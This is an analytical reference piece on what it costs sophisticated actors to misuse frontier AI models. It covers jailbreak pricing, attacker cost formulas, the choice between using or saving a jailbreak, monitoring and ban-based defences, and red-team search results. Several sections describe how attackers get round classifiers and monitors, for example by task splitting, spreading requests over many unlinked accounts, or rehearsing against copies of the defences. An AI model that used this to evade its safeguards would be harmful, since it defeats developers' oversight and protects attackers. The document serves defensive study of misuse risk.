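# What it costs sophisticated actors to misuse capable AI models

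## Misuse, sophisticated actors and the routes open to them

AI misuse means a person directing an AI model to do harm. That person may be an amateur with a grudge or a sophisticated actor, meaning a person or group with skill, money and patience, such as a state service, an organised criminal group or a company insider. Suppose a state hacking group wants a month of expert work from a leading model to find weaknesses in a foreign ministry's network, write software to exploit them and sort the stolen email. The company that runs the model forbids such work and has systems to block it. What must the group spend to get the work anyway?

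Sophisticated actors have several routes to harmful work and will weigh them against each other. The difficulty of a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, is the familiar measure of how hard misuse is, but it covers only one route. Each route requires its own mix of time, skill and money, and carries its own risk of detection. The questions are then what each route requires of a determined actor, whether resistance to jailbreaks is the right measure of safety against such an actor, and how misuse compares with the harm that AI agents may do unprompted.

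### What counts as misuse

*Addressing Misuse*, a web summary of one safety strategy for advanced AI, adds a condition to the definition of misuse: the harmful use must go against the developer's wishes. This covers the state hacking group but excludes a developer that uses its own model to do harm, and it doesn't clearly cover a government that lawfully commands a developer. Those actors may have the cheapest route of all, so a definition that omits them would decide part of the cost question in advance.

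Misaligned autonomous work differs from misuse in that the user means no harm. An AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with tools and little supervision) pursues ends that neither its developer nor its user intended. *Risk Areas*, a companion page, lists security, access restrictions and monitoring as remedies for misuse, since they keep bad actors away from dangerous abilities. For misalignment, it starts with measures that act on the model itself, such as closer oversight. The two problems can overlap in practice. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pointed out in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that when one AI feeds another an input that makes it behave badly, the technical problem is in a sense the same as jailbreaking, where the input usually comes from a human.

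How much a misuse matters depends on uplift, which is how much more the actor can do with the model than with other available tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have helped an attacker greatly. The same output today would give the attacker no uplift, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

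Uplift also depends on the user's existing expertise. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a trial in which novices with access to leading models did biosecurity tasks about four times as accurately as novices who had only internet search. A state programme with trained virologists starts from a much higher baseline, so a trial of novices can't show the programme's uplift. A well-staffed service may lack labour more than knowledge, and its gain would then be in speed and scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) tracks both in real operations, along with depth.

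### The layers of defence

Safeguards are everything a developer does to stop misuse. Developers use several at once, on the theory that an attacker who gets past one will still face the next.

The first defence is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. The defence is stored in the model's weights, its trained parameters, so every copy of the weights includes it. But anyone who has the weights can remove it with further training.

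Classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. In the two-stage design that Anthropic describes, a lightweight probe checks the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier, which examines both sides of the conversation. Together, the two stages add about 1% to computing costs. The greater burden falls on honest users. Because classifiers make mistakes, the company sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was much larger than in any earlier launch.

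Some jailbreaks get past the classifier but are of little use to an attacker because they obtain only harmless material from inside the margin. A narrow jailbreak unblocks a single behaviour, which may be harmful, but the attacker needs a new trick for the next step of the project. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a field. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at a success rate above 75% in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Even a universal jailbreak may cause capability loss, a drop in the quality of the model's work when it is jailbroken. For a month of expert work, that loss could matter as much as the cost of finding the technique.

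In account monitoring, the developer reviews past traffic for patterns that no single exchange reveals, then closes the account. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* expresses doubt that anyone can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The company says it aims to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to quickly shut down any that succeed, and it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help it do so. Monitoring should hinder a state hacking group more than someone who wants one forbidden answer, because a month of work leaves much more traffic to review. However, closing the group's account hinders it only if another account is hard to get.

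The last layer is vetted access, under which a developer gives a model's most dangerous abilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. It is needed because attackers and defenders do some of the same work. A tester hired to break into a company's network can make the same request, word for word, as an intruder. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier cannot reliably determine either, so Anthropic blocks such requests on Fable 5. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. This makes a partner's login worth more to an attacker than an ordinary customer's.

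### The actors and what they already have

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have a scale for attackers that gives rough numbers for these differences. They devised it for people who steal AI companies' secrets, but it also gives an idea of what each kind of actor could spend on misuse. The version below is from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Each budget is the maximum for one operation.

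| Level | Typical actor | People and time | Budget | Already in hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure |
| 2 | Professional hacker | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack tools |
| 3 | Crime syndicate | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| 4 | State service, standard operation | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
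| 5 | State service, top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

On these figures, an amateur could not afford a jailbreak that cost $100,000 to find. Finding it would take a tenth of a crime syndicate's budget for one operation, and one per cent of a state's budget for a routine operation. The most capable states can run more than a hundred routine operations a year.

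The lone novice has little except time and needs the model for its expertise. A criminal group already has the expertise and the tools, and wants more victims per week. A state service has all that plus legal protection at home, and can wait. Insiders fit the scale badly, because they have access but may have almost no money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still put them at level three, beside crime syndicates, because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. A lawful authority, such as a company's chief executive or a government that commands the use of a model, is not on the scale because it has nothing to break into.

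Developers do not agree on which of these people they are defending against. Zhang collected descriptions of attackers from twelve developers' published safety policies. For weapons of mass destruction, Amazon plans for "a non-subject matter expert". Magic, a start-up, imagined a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Google DeepMind names well-resourced state actors as a concern in cyberattacks. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker. A safeguard that stops a non-expert could be ineffective against a state actor, and a reader of the Amazon and Google DeepMind policies would have trouble telling which kind of attacker a company's tests show it can stop.

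### Eight routes

An actor who wants harmful work from a capable model can get it in at least eight ways.

- A jailbreak extracts forbidden help from the developer's own service, at a price that in July 2026 ran from about $58 for a universal jailbreak of one leading model to no success against two others, in tests by Timm and colleagues.
- Task splitting divides a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, so that a classifier judging them one at a time has nothing to block.
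- Stolen or false accounts hide who is asking, and demand for them is strong: Google Cloud describes automated pipelines for registering accounts, and SecurityBrief, citing Google's research, reports that average underground prices for AI credentials more than doubled during 2026.
- An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, works on the actor's own machines, where the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw it, though Zhang cites an estimate that such models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year.
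- Distillation trains one model on another's answers in order to copy its abilities, and Anthropic warns that the original's safeguards do not carry over to the copy.
- Stolen weights give the actor the leading model itself, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* relates that security reviews placed both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale.
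- Insider access lets an employee misuse a model, or pass it to someone else, from behind the outer defences.
- Authorised use needs no trick, because a government or a company's leadership with lawful control over a model can order the work.

Actors can combine these routes. A stolen account gives the state hacking group access to the model, but the group must still phrase its requests so that the model helps, which means splitting the task or finding a jailbreak. The safeguards also work much better against some routes than others. Classifiers and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover a model running on someone else's. Refusal training stays in downloaded or stolen weights until the new holder removes it. A measurement of how well a model resists jailbreaks is therefore good evidence about actors who have to use the developer's service and ask openly for what they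 want, but at best partial evidence about the rest.

### Two meanings of misuse

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made a related complaint in late 2024 in *Buck's Shortform*, his thread of short posts on the AI Alignment Forum. He argued that people use "misuse" for two threats that need separate analysis and remedies.

One threat from misuse is that weak actors gain dangerous abilities. The standard example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a biological weapon it could not design today. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, made a serious attempt at such weapons and failed. Shlegeris added that this threat is a huge problem only where AI helps attackers much more than defenders. The other threat is that people who already have power gain far more of it over everyone else. A head of government might use AI to seize permanent control of the state, or the head of an AI company might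 use its systems to become a dictator.

Refusals work mainly against terrorists, who use the model as customers and lack the knowledge themselves, so a model that reliably declines leaves them roughly where they were. An AI company decides what its models refuse, so its head could have one trained to refuse nothing. A government might take the model over. For these cases Shlegeris suggested transparency, so that a small conspiracy cannot act unseen, along with computer security and protection against insiders. Another commenter, jbash, doubted that even these measures would be enough, because the people to fear most "will be fully authorized to misuse" the models.

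The state hacking group falls between the two meanings. It is already powerful, but it is an outsider to a foreign AI company, so it faces the same refusals and classifiers as any customer. Unlike the terrorists, it has the resources to get around them. Strength and authorisation are separate properties, though they go together in Shlegeris's examples.

Fabien Roger, another researcher, replied in the same thread that refusals may hinder powerful insiders too. If a chief executive wanted a model's help with a takeover, the ordinary model would probably refuse anything egregious, so the executive would need a "helpful-only" version, one without the training to refuse. The company can restrict access to that version, and requesting it may alert other people. But if the ordinary model is easy to jailbreak, the executive doesn't need the helpful-only version. The company would then have to put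 checks on every use of every model, and Roger doubted that it could do so without destroying the productivity gains from using them.

The argument is good, but it holds only if there are checks that the executive cannot quietly remove and if the request looks egregious. Roger conceded that much concentration of power comes from people in power doing what they normally do, such as increasing surveillance of dissidents. Roger thought that robust refusals and security against insiders are both more or less useless against that.

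## Theoretical models of how an attacker chooses

The price of a jailbreak doesn't tell an attacker what a finished piece of work will cost. That also depends on how much the attacker gets done before the developer closes the way in, and on how often the model's output is good enough to use. A short formula combines these. It is an illustration made for this reference, not a published model:

cost per completed task = F/n + c/q

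Suppose an attacker spends F finding a way to misuse a model and completes n tasks before the developer blocks it. Each attempt at a task costs c and produces usable work with probability q. If the attempts are independent, the attacker needs 1/q of them per task on average, so a finished task costs an average of c/q + F/n.

### The cost of a finished task

Suppose F is $14,000. FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the tests by Timm and colleagues, estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that a universal jailbreak of either of the two best-defended models it tested, if one exists, would cost more than that to find with its tools. Suppose also, more arbitrarily, that an attempt costs $5 and works half the time. If the jailbreak lasts for 50 tasks, each task costs $290, of which $280 is for entry and $10 is for attempts. If the developer closes it after two tasks, each task costs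 $7,010.

Detecting jailbreaks quickly can therefore raise an attacker's costs as much as making them expensive to find. Without faster detection, the developer would have to make jailbreaks 25 times as expensive to find, at $350,000 each, to raise the cost per task from $290 to $7,010. But fast detection achieves little when jailbreaks are cheap to find. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5, the weakest model it tested, for $58. If the developer closes that jailbreak after two tasks, the attacker has paid $39 per task and may need only another $58 to find a replacement.

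In the formula, capability loss lowers q. This hardly matters in the example, where a jailbreak that cut q from 0.5 to 0.25 would add $10 to the cost of a task. It matters when someone has to check the work. If an expert who costs $100 an hour spends an hour checking each attempt, c rises to $105 and a finished task costs $210 in attempts, however long the jailbreak lasts. Checking may be the larger expense for the state hacking group that wants expert work against a foreign ministry, though the group already has experts on salary.

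*TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, measures something close to the c/q term. It divides the attacker's average effort per harmful behaviour by the share of behaviours on which the attack succeeds, then compares the result with the same figure for an undefended model. A score of 10 means that a successful jailbreak takes ten times as much effort with the defence as without it. The score has no counterpart to n, so a defence that shuts the attacker out after two tasks can score the same as one that never detects the attacker. Estimating n requires records of real misuse rather than jailbreak tests.

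The illustration leaves out punishment. An insider whom the developer identifies can lose a job and perhaps go to prison, and a spy service can lose an operation that took a year to prepare. The illustration also treats F as known, although an attacker may spend $14,000 and find nothing. It therefore understates what the attacker spends and risks on the jailbreak.

### Taking the cheapest route

An attacker can do the same calculation for every route. One route is to run an open-weight model on the attacker's own machines. No developer can cut off this route, so n has no limit and F/n shrinks towards zero. If the model succeeds at one attempt in twenty, at $5 an attempt, a finished task costs about $100. The attacker should prefer that to the $290 jailbreak of a far better model, unless the jailbreak would last for at least 156 tasks. Making the better model even harder to jailbreak would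 not raise this attacker's costs.

The comparison reverses for work that the open model cannot do in any number of attempts. Safeguards on a leading model therefore protect most against tasks that nothing else available to the attacker can do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues similarly that an attacker refused by one commercial model will probably try several more, so the available leading model with the weakest safeguards largely determines how secure the rest are.

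Ordinary hacking offers some evidence that attackers economise in this way. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) assumes a large fixed cost for building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The attacker earns less from each exploit as potential victims install patches, and builds a new one only when the old one no longer earns enough. The paper tests this against some two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec. Among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

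Those data describe mass attackers, who go after any vulnerable machine. Allodi and colleagues exclude the specialised groups that pursue a few valuable targets, and they concede that a shortage of exploit writers might explain some of the pattern. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* reports that states' mature cyber commands and intelligence organisations still mainly use known exploits, although unknown ones are especially good for breaking in. Evidently, being able to afford an expensive method gives an attacker little reason to choose it.

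### Using a jailbreak now or saving it

The cost formula describes how an attacker chooses among routes on a given day. An attacker who has already found a strong jailbreak must also decide when to use it. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a July 2026 blog post, models that decision. The post defines a jailbreak more broadly than usual, as any technique for extracting harmful work, including systems that split a task across several agents.

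Two things happen while the attacker waits. The jailbreak may stop working, because the developer improves its classifiers, someone else finds and reports the same trick, or the trick fails on the next model. Meanwhile the AI models improve, so a jailbreak that still works obtains more valuable help. Let Δ be the delay in months. If the jailbreak has a half-life of h months, the chance that it survives the delay is 2^(−Δ/h). If AI capabilities double every τ months, and each doubling adds one more unit of value, then a working jailbreak is worth 1 + Δ/τ times what it is worth today. A jailbreak that would earn a criminal $100 now would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting is the product:

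U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

To find the best delay, differentiate with respect to Δ:

U′(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × [1/τ − (ln 2/h)(1 + Δ/τ)]

The factor outside the brackets is never zero, so the maximum comes where the brackets equal zero. Multiplying through by τh/ln 2 gives h/ln 2 = τ + Δ. Since nobody can wait a negative time, the best delay is

Δ* = max(0, h/ln 2 − τ)

The post sets τ to 4.3 months, based on a finding by the organisation METR (2026). METR measures the length of task that AI agents can complete, defined by the time a human expert needs, and found that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023. If a jailbreak has a half-life of two months, 2/0.693 − 4.3 is negative, so the attacker should use it at once. If the half-life is six months, the attacker should wait 8.7 − 4.3, or about 4.4 months. Waiting is better only if the half-life is longer than τ ln 2, which is about three months.

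| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Expected value, if using it now = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.90 |
| 24 months | 30.3 months | 42% | 3.35 |

At six months the incentive to wait is weak, because the attacker gains 22% in expected value but accepts a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. A criminal group with wages to pay might well refuse that gamble. At two years the incentive is strong. If many capable attackers hold jailbreaks that last that long, the attacks developers see today come disproportionately from people with poor jailbreaks or no patience, and current safeguards look better than they are. The post draws roughly this conclusion. Paid red-team tests should be less misleading, since testers earn money by revealing what works.

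### Who would wait

The post's author thinks it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as states stockpile exploits for unknown software flaws (zero-days). RAND estimated that keeping five or more cyber weapons usable for five years would cost one programme between $125 million and $375 million. States can afford this and already stockpile exploits, which makes stockpiling jailbreaks plausible but isn't evidence that anyone does it.

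Zero-days also last much longer than three months. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports an average life expectancy of 6.9 years for exploits in a collection that RAND studied. About a quarter last less than 18 months and another quarter last more than nine and a half years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The July 2026 post gives a median of five years. If the half-life were five years, the attacker would wait almost seven years under the post's formula, by which time the technology might be unrecognisable. Jailbreaks probably stop working much sooner, because they have to survive each new model and each retrained classifier. But the post reports no measured half-life for jailbreaks, and its prediction depends mostly on that number.

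An older model of hacking shows what else decides the matter. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, separated two ways in which a cyber weapon can survive. Its persistence, P, is the chance that it still works next year if the attacker leaves it unused. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it still works next year after the attacker has used it. The stakes vary from year to year, and the attacker uses the weapon only when they reach a threshold T. If π is the chance of that happening in a given year, G the average gain when it does, and w the value today of a dollar next year, then the weapon is worth

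V = πG / [(1 − wP) + πw(P − S)]

The attacker picks the threshold T that makes V largest. In Axelrod and Iliev's example, a die roll sets the stakes from 1 to 6, and w is 0.9. With persistence at 10% and stealth at 5%, the attacker should use the weapon whatever the roll. With persistence at 100% and stealth at 50%, the attacker should wait for a roll of at least 4. Unlike persistence, higher stealth lowers the best threshold. At 80% persistence, raising stealth from 10% to 80% lowers it from 3 to 1, because an attacker who can use a weapon again next year loses little by using it today.

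The July 2026 model has an equivalent of persistence but not of stealth. It includes only one payoff for the attacker, on the day of use. If the jailbreak would still work after being used, the attacker should start now and continue as models improve. Waiting makes sense only if using the jailbreak would expose it and it would keep working if left unused.

Axelrod and Iliev also found that it is better to wait when a few rare events matter far more than the rest. When stakes are constant, the best policy is to start using the weapon as soon as possible and keep using it for as long as possible, as in their example of criminals with stolen credit card details. The state hacking group's routine espionage is closer to the criminals' case, whereas a service preparing to disable a power grid in a future war has strong reason to save its best jailbreak. Records of everyday misuse would therefore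 be least useful for predicting this second kind of attack, which developers would most want to foresee.

Others doubted that anyone could apply such a model. According to a post on a University of Kent blog, the user must guess some probabilities and then measure things that nobody can measure, including the effect of an attack. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin proposed an alternative model with fewer such quantities. The jailbreak model is simpler still and needs only h and τ, but this simplicity depends on strong assumptions about value and defenders.

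### How value grows and whether defenders patch

METR's trend describes capability, and how the value of misuse grows with capability is a guess. The post assumes that value rises by equal amounts while capability rises exponentially, and says that this could be wrong in either direction. If value also doubled every τ months, expected value would be 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/h), which has no peak. An attacker would then wait forever if the jailbreak's half-life were above 4.3 months, and otherwise would not wait at all. At the other extreme, a fraudster who needs only fluent emails gains almost nothing from a better model and should act now.

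The growth rate has become harder to measure too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. If the true doubling time were half as long, even a jailbreak with a two-month half-life would be worth holding for about three weeks before use.

An attacker who could use an open-weight model instead should count only the uplift, which is the leading model's advantage over the open one. If open models stay the same number of months behind, that advantage is constant under the post's linear assumption, because both kinds of model gain one unit of value per doubling. The jailbreak decays while the advantage stays the same, so the attacker should use it immediately. Saving it makes sense for tasks that open models will remain unable to do, or for an attacker who expects the gap to widen.

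The post's other assumption is that defenders strengthen their safeguards after they discover an attack. According to the post, this may be false for some developers, whose new models sometimes fall to very common jailbreaks. FAR.AI found some of the building blocks for its successful attacks on public forums and in code repositories, where a simple search finds them in about fifteen minutes. If a developer doesn't patch, a jailbreak keeps working whether an attacker saves it or uses it, so attackers have no reason to save it. Stockpiling makes most sense against a developer that quickly patches the jailbreaks it sees but seldom finds one before an attacker uses it.

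Jailbreaks that attackers are holding back stop working sooner when outsiders find and report the same ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes two reporting channels at Anthropic. The company runs a closed programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, while anyone may report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and may publish it once the timing is agreed. The cyber programme can shorten the life of a jailbreak that a well-meaning researcher also discovers, but it pays nothing, so it won't tempt an attacker to sell one.

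### Whether refusals have to be robust

If the number of tasks an attacker can complete before detection matters as much as how hard it is to get started, a developer might tolerate models that are easy to jailbreak and concentrate on catching the people who jailbreak them. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* proposed this when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current, arguing that models no more robust than those could be safe enough to offer to customers with the right measures in place.

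The plan to prevent biological weapons attacks assumes that a small team without top experts would need hundreds or thousands of answers from the AI, equivalent to many hours of expert advice. The developer would first remove the relevant biology from the training data of its main model. Researchers who needed biology would use a separate version, at perhaps five times the price, after showing a passport or similar identification. A varied set of AI monitors would score every exchange on that version, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones, perhaps 1%. Anyone the experts caught attempting a jailbreak would permanently lose access, and the developer would report suspected bioterrorists to the FBI.

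Even quite poor monitors could catch most users who need many dangerous queries. Suppose humans can read only one query in a thousand, and the monitors pass a dangerous query to them just 5% of the time. The chance of missing all 100 queries from a user who needs 100 dangerous ones is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the developer would catch 99.4% of such users before they finish. If more than 200 people tried, one would probably get through. For that case, Redwood Research suggested a rule that the developer must shut down the service or make its monitoring much more reliable once more than three FBI investigations are open.

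The developer is much less likely to catch attackers who need only a few answers. On the same figures, it catches only 40% of users who need ten queries. Redwood Research acknowledged that between one and 30 very good answers could be dangerous, but doubted that they would help much and said this might be a crux.

Cybercrime requires a different plan, because a developer can't easily remove hacking skill from a general model that writes code. But there are already thousands of paid hackers, so unless a model is vastly better than they are, it does harm mainly by making their labour cheaper. Redwood Research guessed that damage might stay below $100 million as long as criminals made fewer than 100,000 harmful queries. The developer could therefore use cheaper monitoring, estimate the total damage, and demand identification from everyone if the damage grew too large. Redwood Research made clear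 that neither plan helps with open-weight models.

The proposal began as a comment on a post by Aidan O'Gara, who had called for more research on making models robust. O'Gara liked the plan but replied that it still relied on automated monitors, which attackers can fool just as they can fool chatbots. Without robust monitors, the plan would cost more or catch less misuse. Human readers are an expensive substitute. O'Gara estimated that paying someone $5 an hour to spend 15 seconds on each of a ChatGPT subscriber's 300 monthly queries would use up $6.25 of a $20 subscription, and paying $15 an hour would use up almost all of it.

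Much of the disagreement is about the 99.4% figure, which holds only if each query carries an independent 5% risk of being caught. The risks are not independent if an attacker has a jailbreak that reliably fools the monitors. If an attacker has a one in five chance of finding a jailbreak that works on every monitor every time, the developer will catch at most 80% of such attackers, however many queries they send. Redwood Research answered that an attacker would struggle to find such a jailbreak, because the monitors differ from one another and a ban ends the attacker's chance to practise. O'Gara countered that attackers had done well even against systems with several defences, but granted that those systems apparently did not ban anyone, so nobody had tested the effect of bans.

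Both positions are sound for an amateur, who has one passport. A state service can issue as many genuine passports as it likes, and it can practise in private on a copy of the defences built from open models, as Redwood Research would allow its own red team to do. Suppose the state hacking group needs 5,000 requests for its month of work, and the developer catches one harmful request in a thousand. If the group uses a single account, it has a 99.3% chance of being caught at least once. If it spreads the requests over 100 accounts that the developer cannot connect, it would lose about five of them. The jailbreak would still work on the remaining accounts until someone patched it. Stopping this actor therefore depends on whether the developer can link the accounts and learn from the first one it catches.

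### What has changed since

Developers have since adopted parts of both programmes. On robustness, Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time the UK AI Security Institute needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though it still jailbroke every system it tested. On access, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos 5 resembles Redwood Research's separate service for biology, but it covers hacking, for which Redwood Research had expected a separate service to be impractical. The public Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, so its classifiers have to resist attack, much as O'Gara argued.

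The dispute has also become easier to settle by measurement. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of them at Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, describe in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* how a hypothetical developer could combine refusals, monitoring, bans and patches in one estimate of risk. A red team records how long it takes to get each additional harmful request answered. Testers keep their accounts throughout, and the developer adds time to their scores to account for bans, based on a separate test of how hard a ban is to get around.

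The time then enters a formula. Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt succeeds after the attacker has worked on it for time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend. With a attempts a year and damage D from each success, the yearly risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards leave f alone and stretch p. If an attacker could make Q requests a day on an unguarded model, and getting round the safeguards for r requests takes an extra E(r) days, then

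p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

A novice who needs 100 requests and can make five a day would take 20 days without safeguards. If evading safeguards adds 60 days, the novice doesn't reach the same chance of success until day 80, and anyone who would give up before then gains less from the model. The uplift is the risk with the model minus the risk without any AI model.

The same method can also be used to estimate how quickly a developer must react. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. With their example values, risk took three months to cross the acceptable threshold, so a developer that responded within one month would be in time. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say the case is hard to make where a few requests can cause significant harm.

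It covers only novices with less than $30,000. Even that budget would cover a $14,000 jailbreak, if one could be found for that price. Sixty days of extra work would barely hinder a state service with 100 specialists and a year to work. The method also requires testers to be more capable than the attackers, and a developer would have trouble hiring a red team more capable than such a service. Allowing a month for a response also assumes that the harm builds up slowly, but an attacker who has saved a jailbreak for a crisis may need the model for only a few days.

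## Red-team measurements of the cost of getting past safeguards

Estimates of the effort a jailbreak takes come mostly from red teams, testers who attack a system so that its developer can fix it. They measure that effort as the money an automated search spends on queries to the model or as the time a skilled person needs. A model that looks almost unbreakable when measured by the money spent on automated search can still take a skilled person less than a working day to break.

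### An automated search against four models

The $58 and $14,000 figures from FAR.AI come from an automated search. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak components, most of them adapted from public sources. These components can combine into more than 100 million different attacks. The team drew 1,000 of these attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from components that tend to work in practice.

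Each variant had to obtain answers to 72 harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests asked for technical details that have little use except to do harm, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half were less technical and stated the harmful purpose openly.

The team screened the variants in three rounds because running every variant on every request would have cost too much. They first tested each variant on eight requests in a field and kept it if it succeeded on at least four. They then tested the remaining variants on 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on at least half went on to all 72. The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applied only in this last round. The table counts variants that were universal in at least one field.

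| Model | Universal among 1,000 random variants | Universal among 500 expert variants | Spending per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding one, by field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; above $14,200 in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; above $14,200 in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every field |
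| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every field |

Experience made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of the random variants were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert red-teamer's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the shares were 2% and 46%. The red-teamer hadn't tuned the 500 variants to any particular model. An experienced attacker would therefore usually need only one or two tries on Grok 4.5, and would spend little beyond the cost of checking that the jailbreak is reliable. Neither kind of search found a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or of their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

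Screening before the model answers probably explains part of the gap between the models. FAR.AI also sent the harmful requests without a jailbreak, and Anthropic's service blocked every one before Fable 5 generated any text. Google's service blocked at least 97% of the biology requests at that stage, but fewer than 3% of those in any other field. Biology is also the only field where the random search found no universal jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5.

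That biology result is weaker evidence than it looks because FAR.AI's automated graders missed many real successes. Three graders judged whether an answer complied, whether it was relevant, and how many harmful details from a checklist it contained. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, they wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. In biology they missed a third. If they missed a third for every variant, a biology jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% and fall short of the threshold. The miss rate must vary somewhat, though, because ten expert variants reached 75% in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The result for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is firmer, because human labellers read 100 answers from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 under attack and, after a second review, found no real successes.

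### Turning a search into a price

The $58 is FAR.AI's spending on Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 jailbreaks that the random search found, which implies total spending of about $3,700. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be versions of the same trick. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what it would cost a thrifty attacker to find the first one. This attacker takes variants in random order, tries each on eight requests, and discards it if it fails on more than half. A variant that passes gets a full test of 103 requests. The test needs that many to have an 80% chance of recognising a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that works only 75% of the time.

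With these numbers filled in, the expected cost is

cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (V/W) × R

In this formula, c is the average price of one request, s is the share of variants that pass the first screen, and V is the number of variants in the pool. W is the sum of all the variants' chances of passing both tests, so the attacker can expect to try V/W variants before one works. R corrects for near-duplicates. It is higher when ten successful variants all exploit one weakness than when each exploits a different one.

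Suppose a request costs two cents, one variant in ten passes the screen, one in 50 passes both tests, and R is 3. Each variant then takes 17.5 requests on average, which cost 35 cents, so the expected cost is $0.35 × 50 × 3 = $52.50. The last column of the table gives the real estimates. An attacker who skips the screen and gives every variant the full test would pay roughly five to eleven times as much.

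When no variant succeeds, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI then sets W to about 3, following a standard statistical rule. If 1,000 random variants all fail, one can be 95% confident that at most about three in 1,000 from the same pool would succeed, so an attacker drawing from that pool would have to try at least about 330 on average. This rule gives the lower bound of $14,200.

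The bound therefore depends heavily on how long FAR.AI searched. Under the formula, twice as many failures would roughly double it, even if the model stayed the same. The same $14,200 applies to Fable 5 in every field and to Grok 4.5 in biology, so it can't be used to rank the two models in biology. It also excludes the labour of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues recommend using the dollar figures to compare models and warn against reading them as an absolute price for attackers who lack the same tools.

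### Attacks that learn from the target

FAR.AI's search left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker observes how the model responds and adjusts the next attempt. Each adaptive attack requires its own search against the live model, which is practical for a handful of requests but would have been impractical for thousands of combinations of variant, model and request. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can do especially well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

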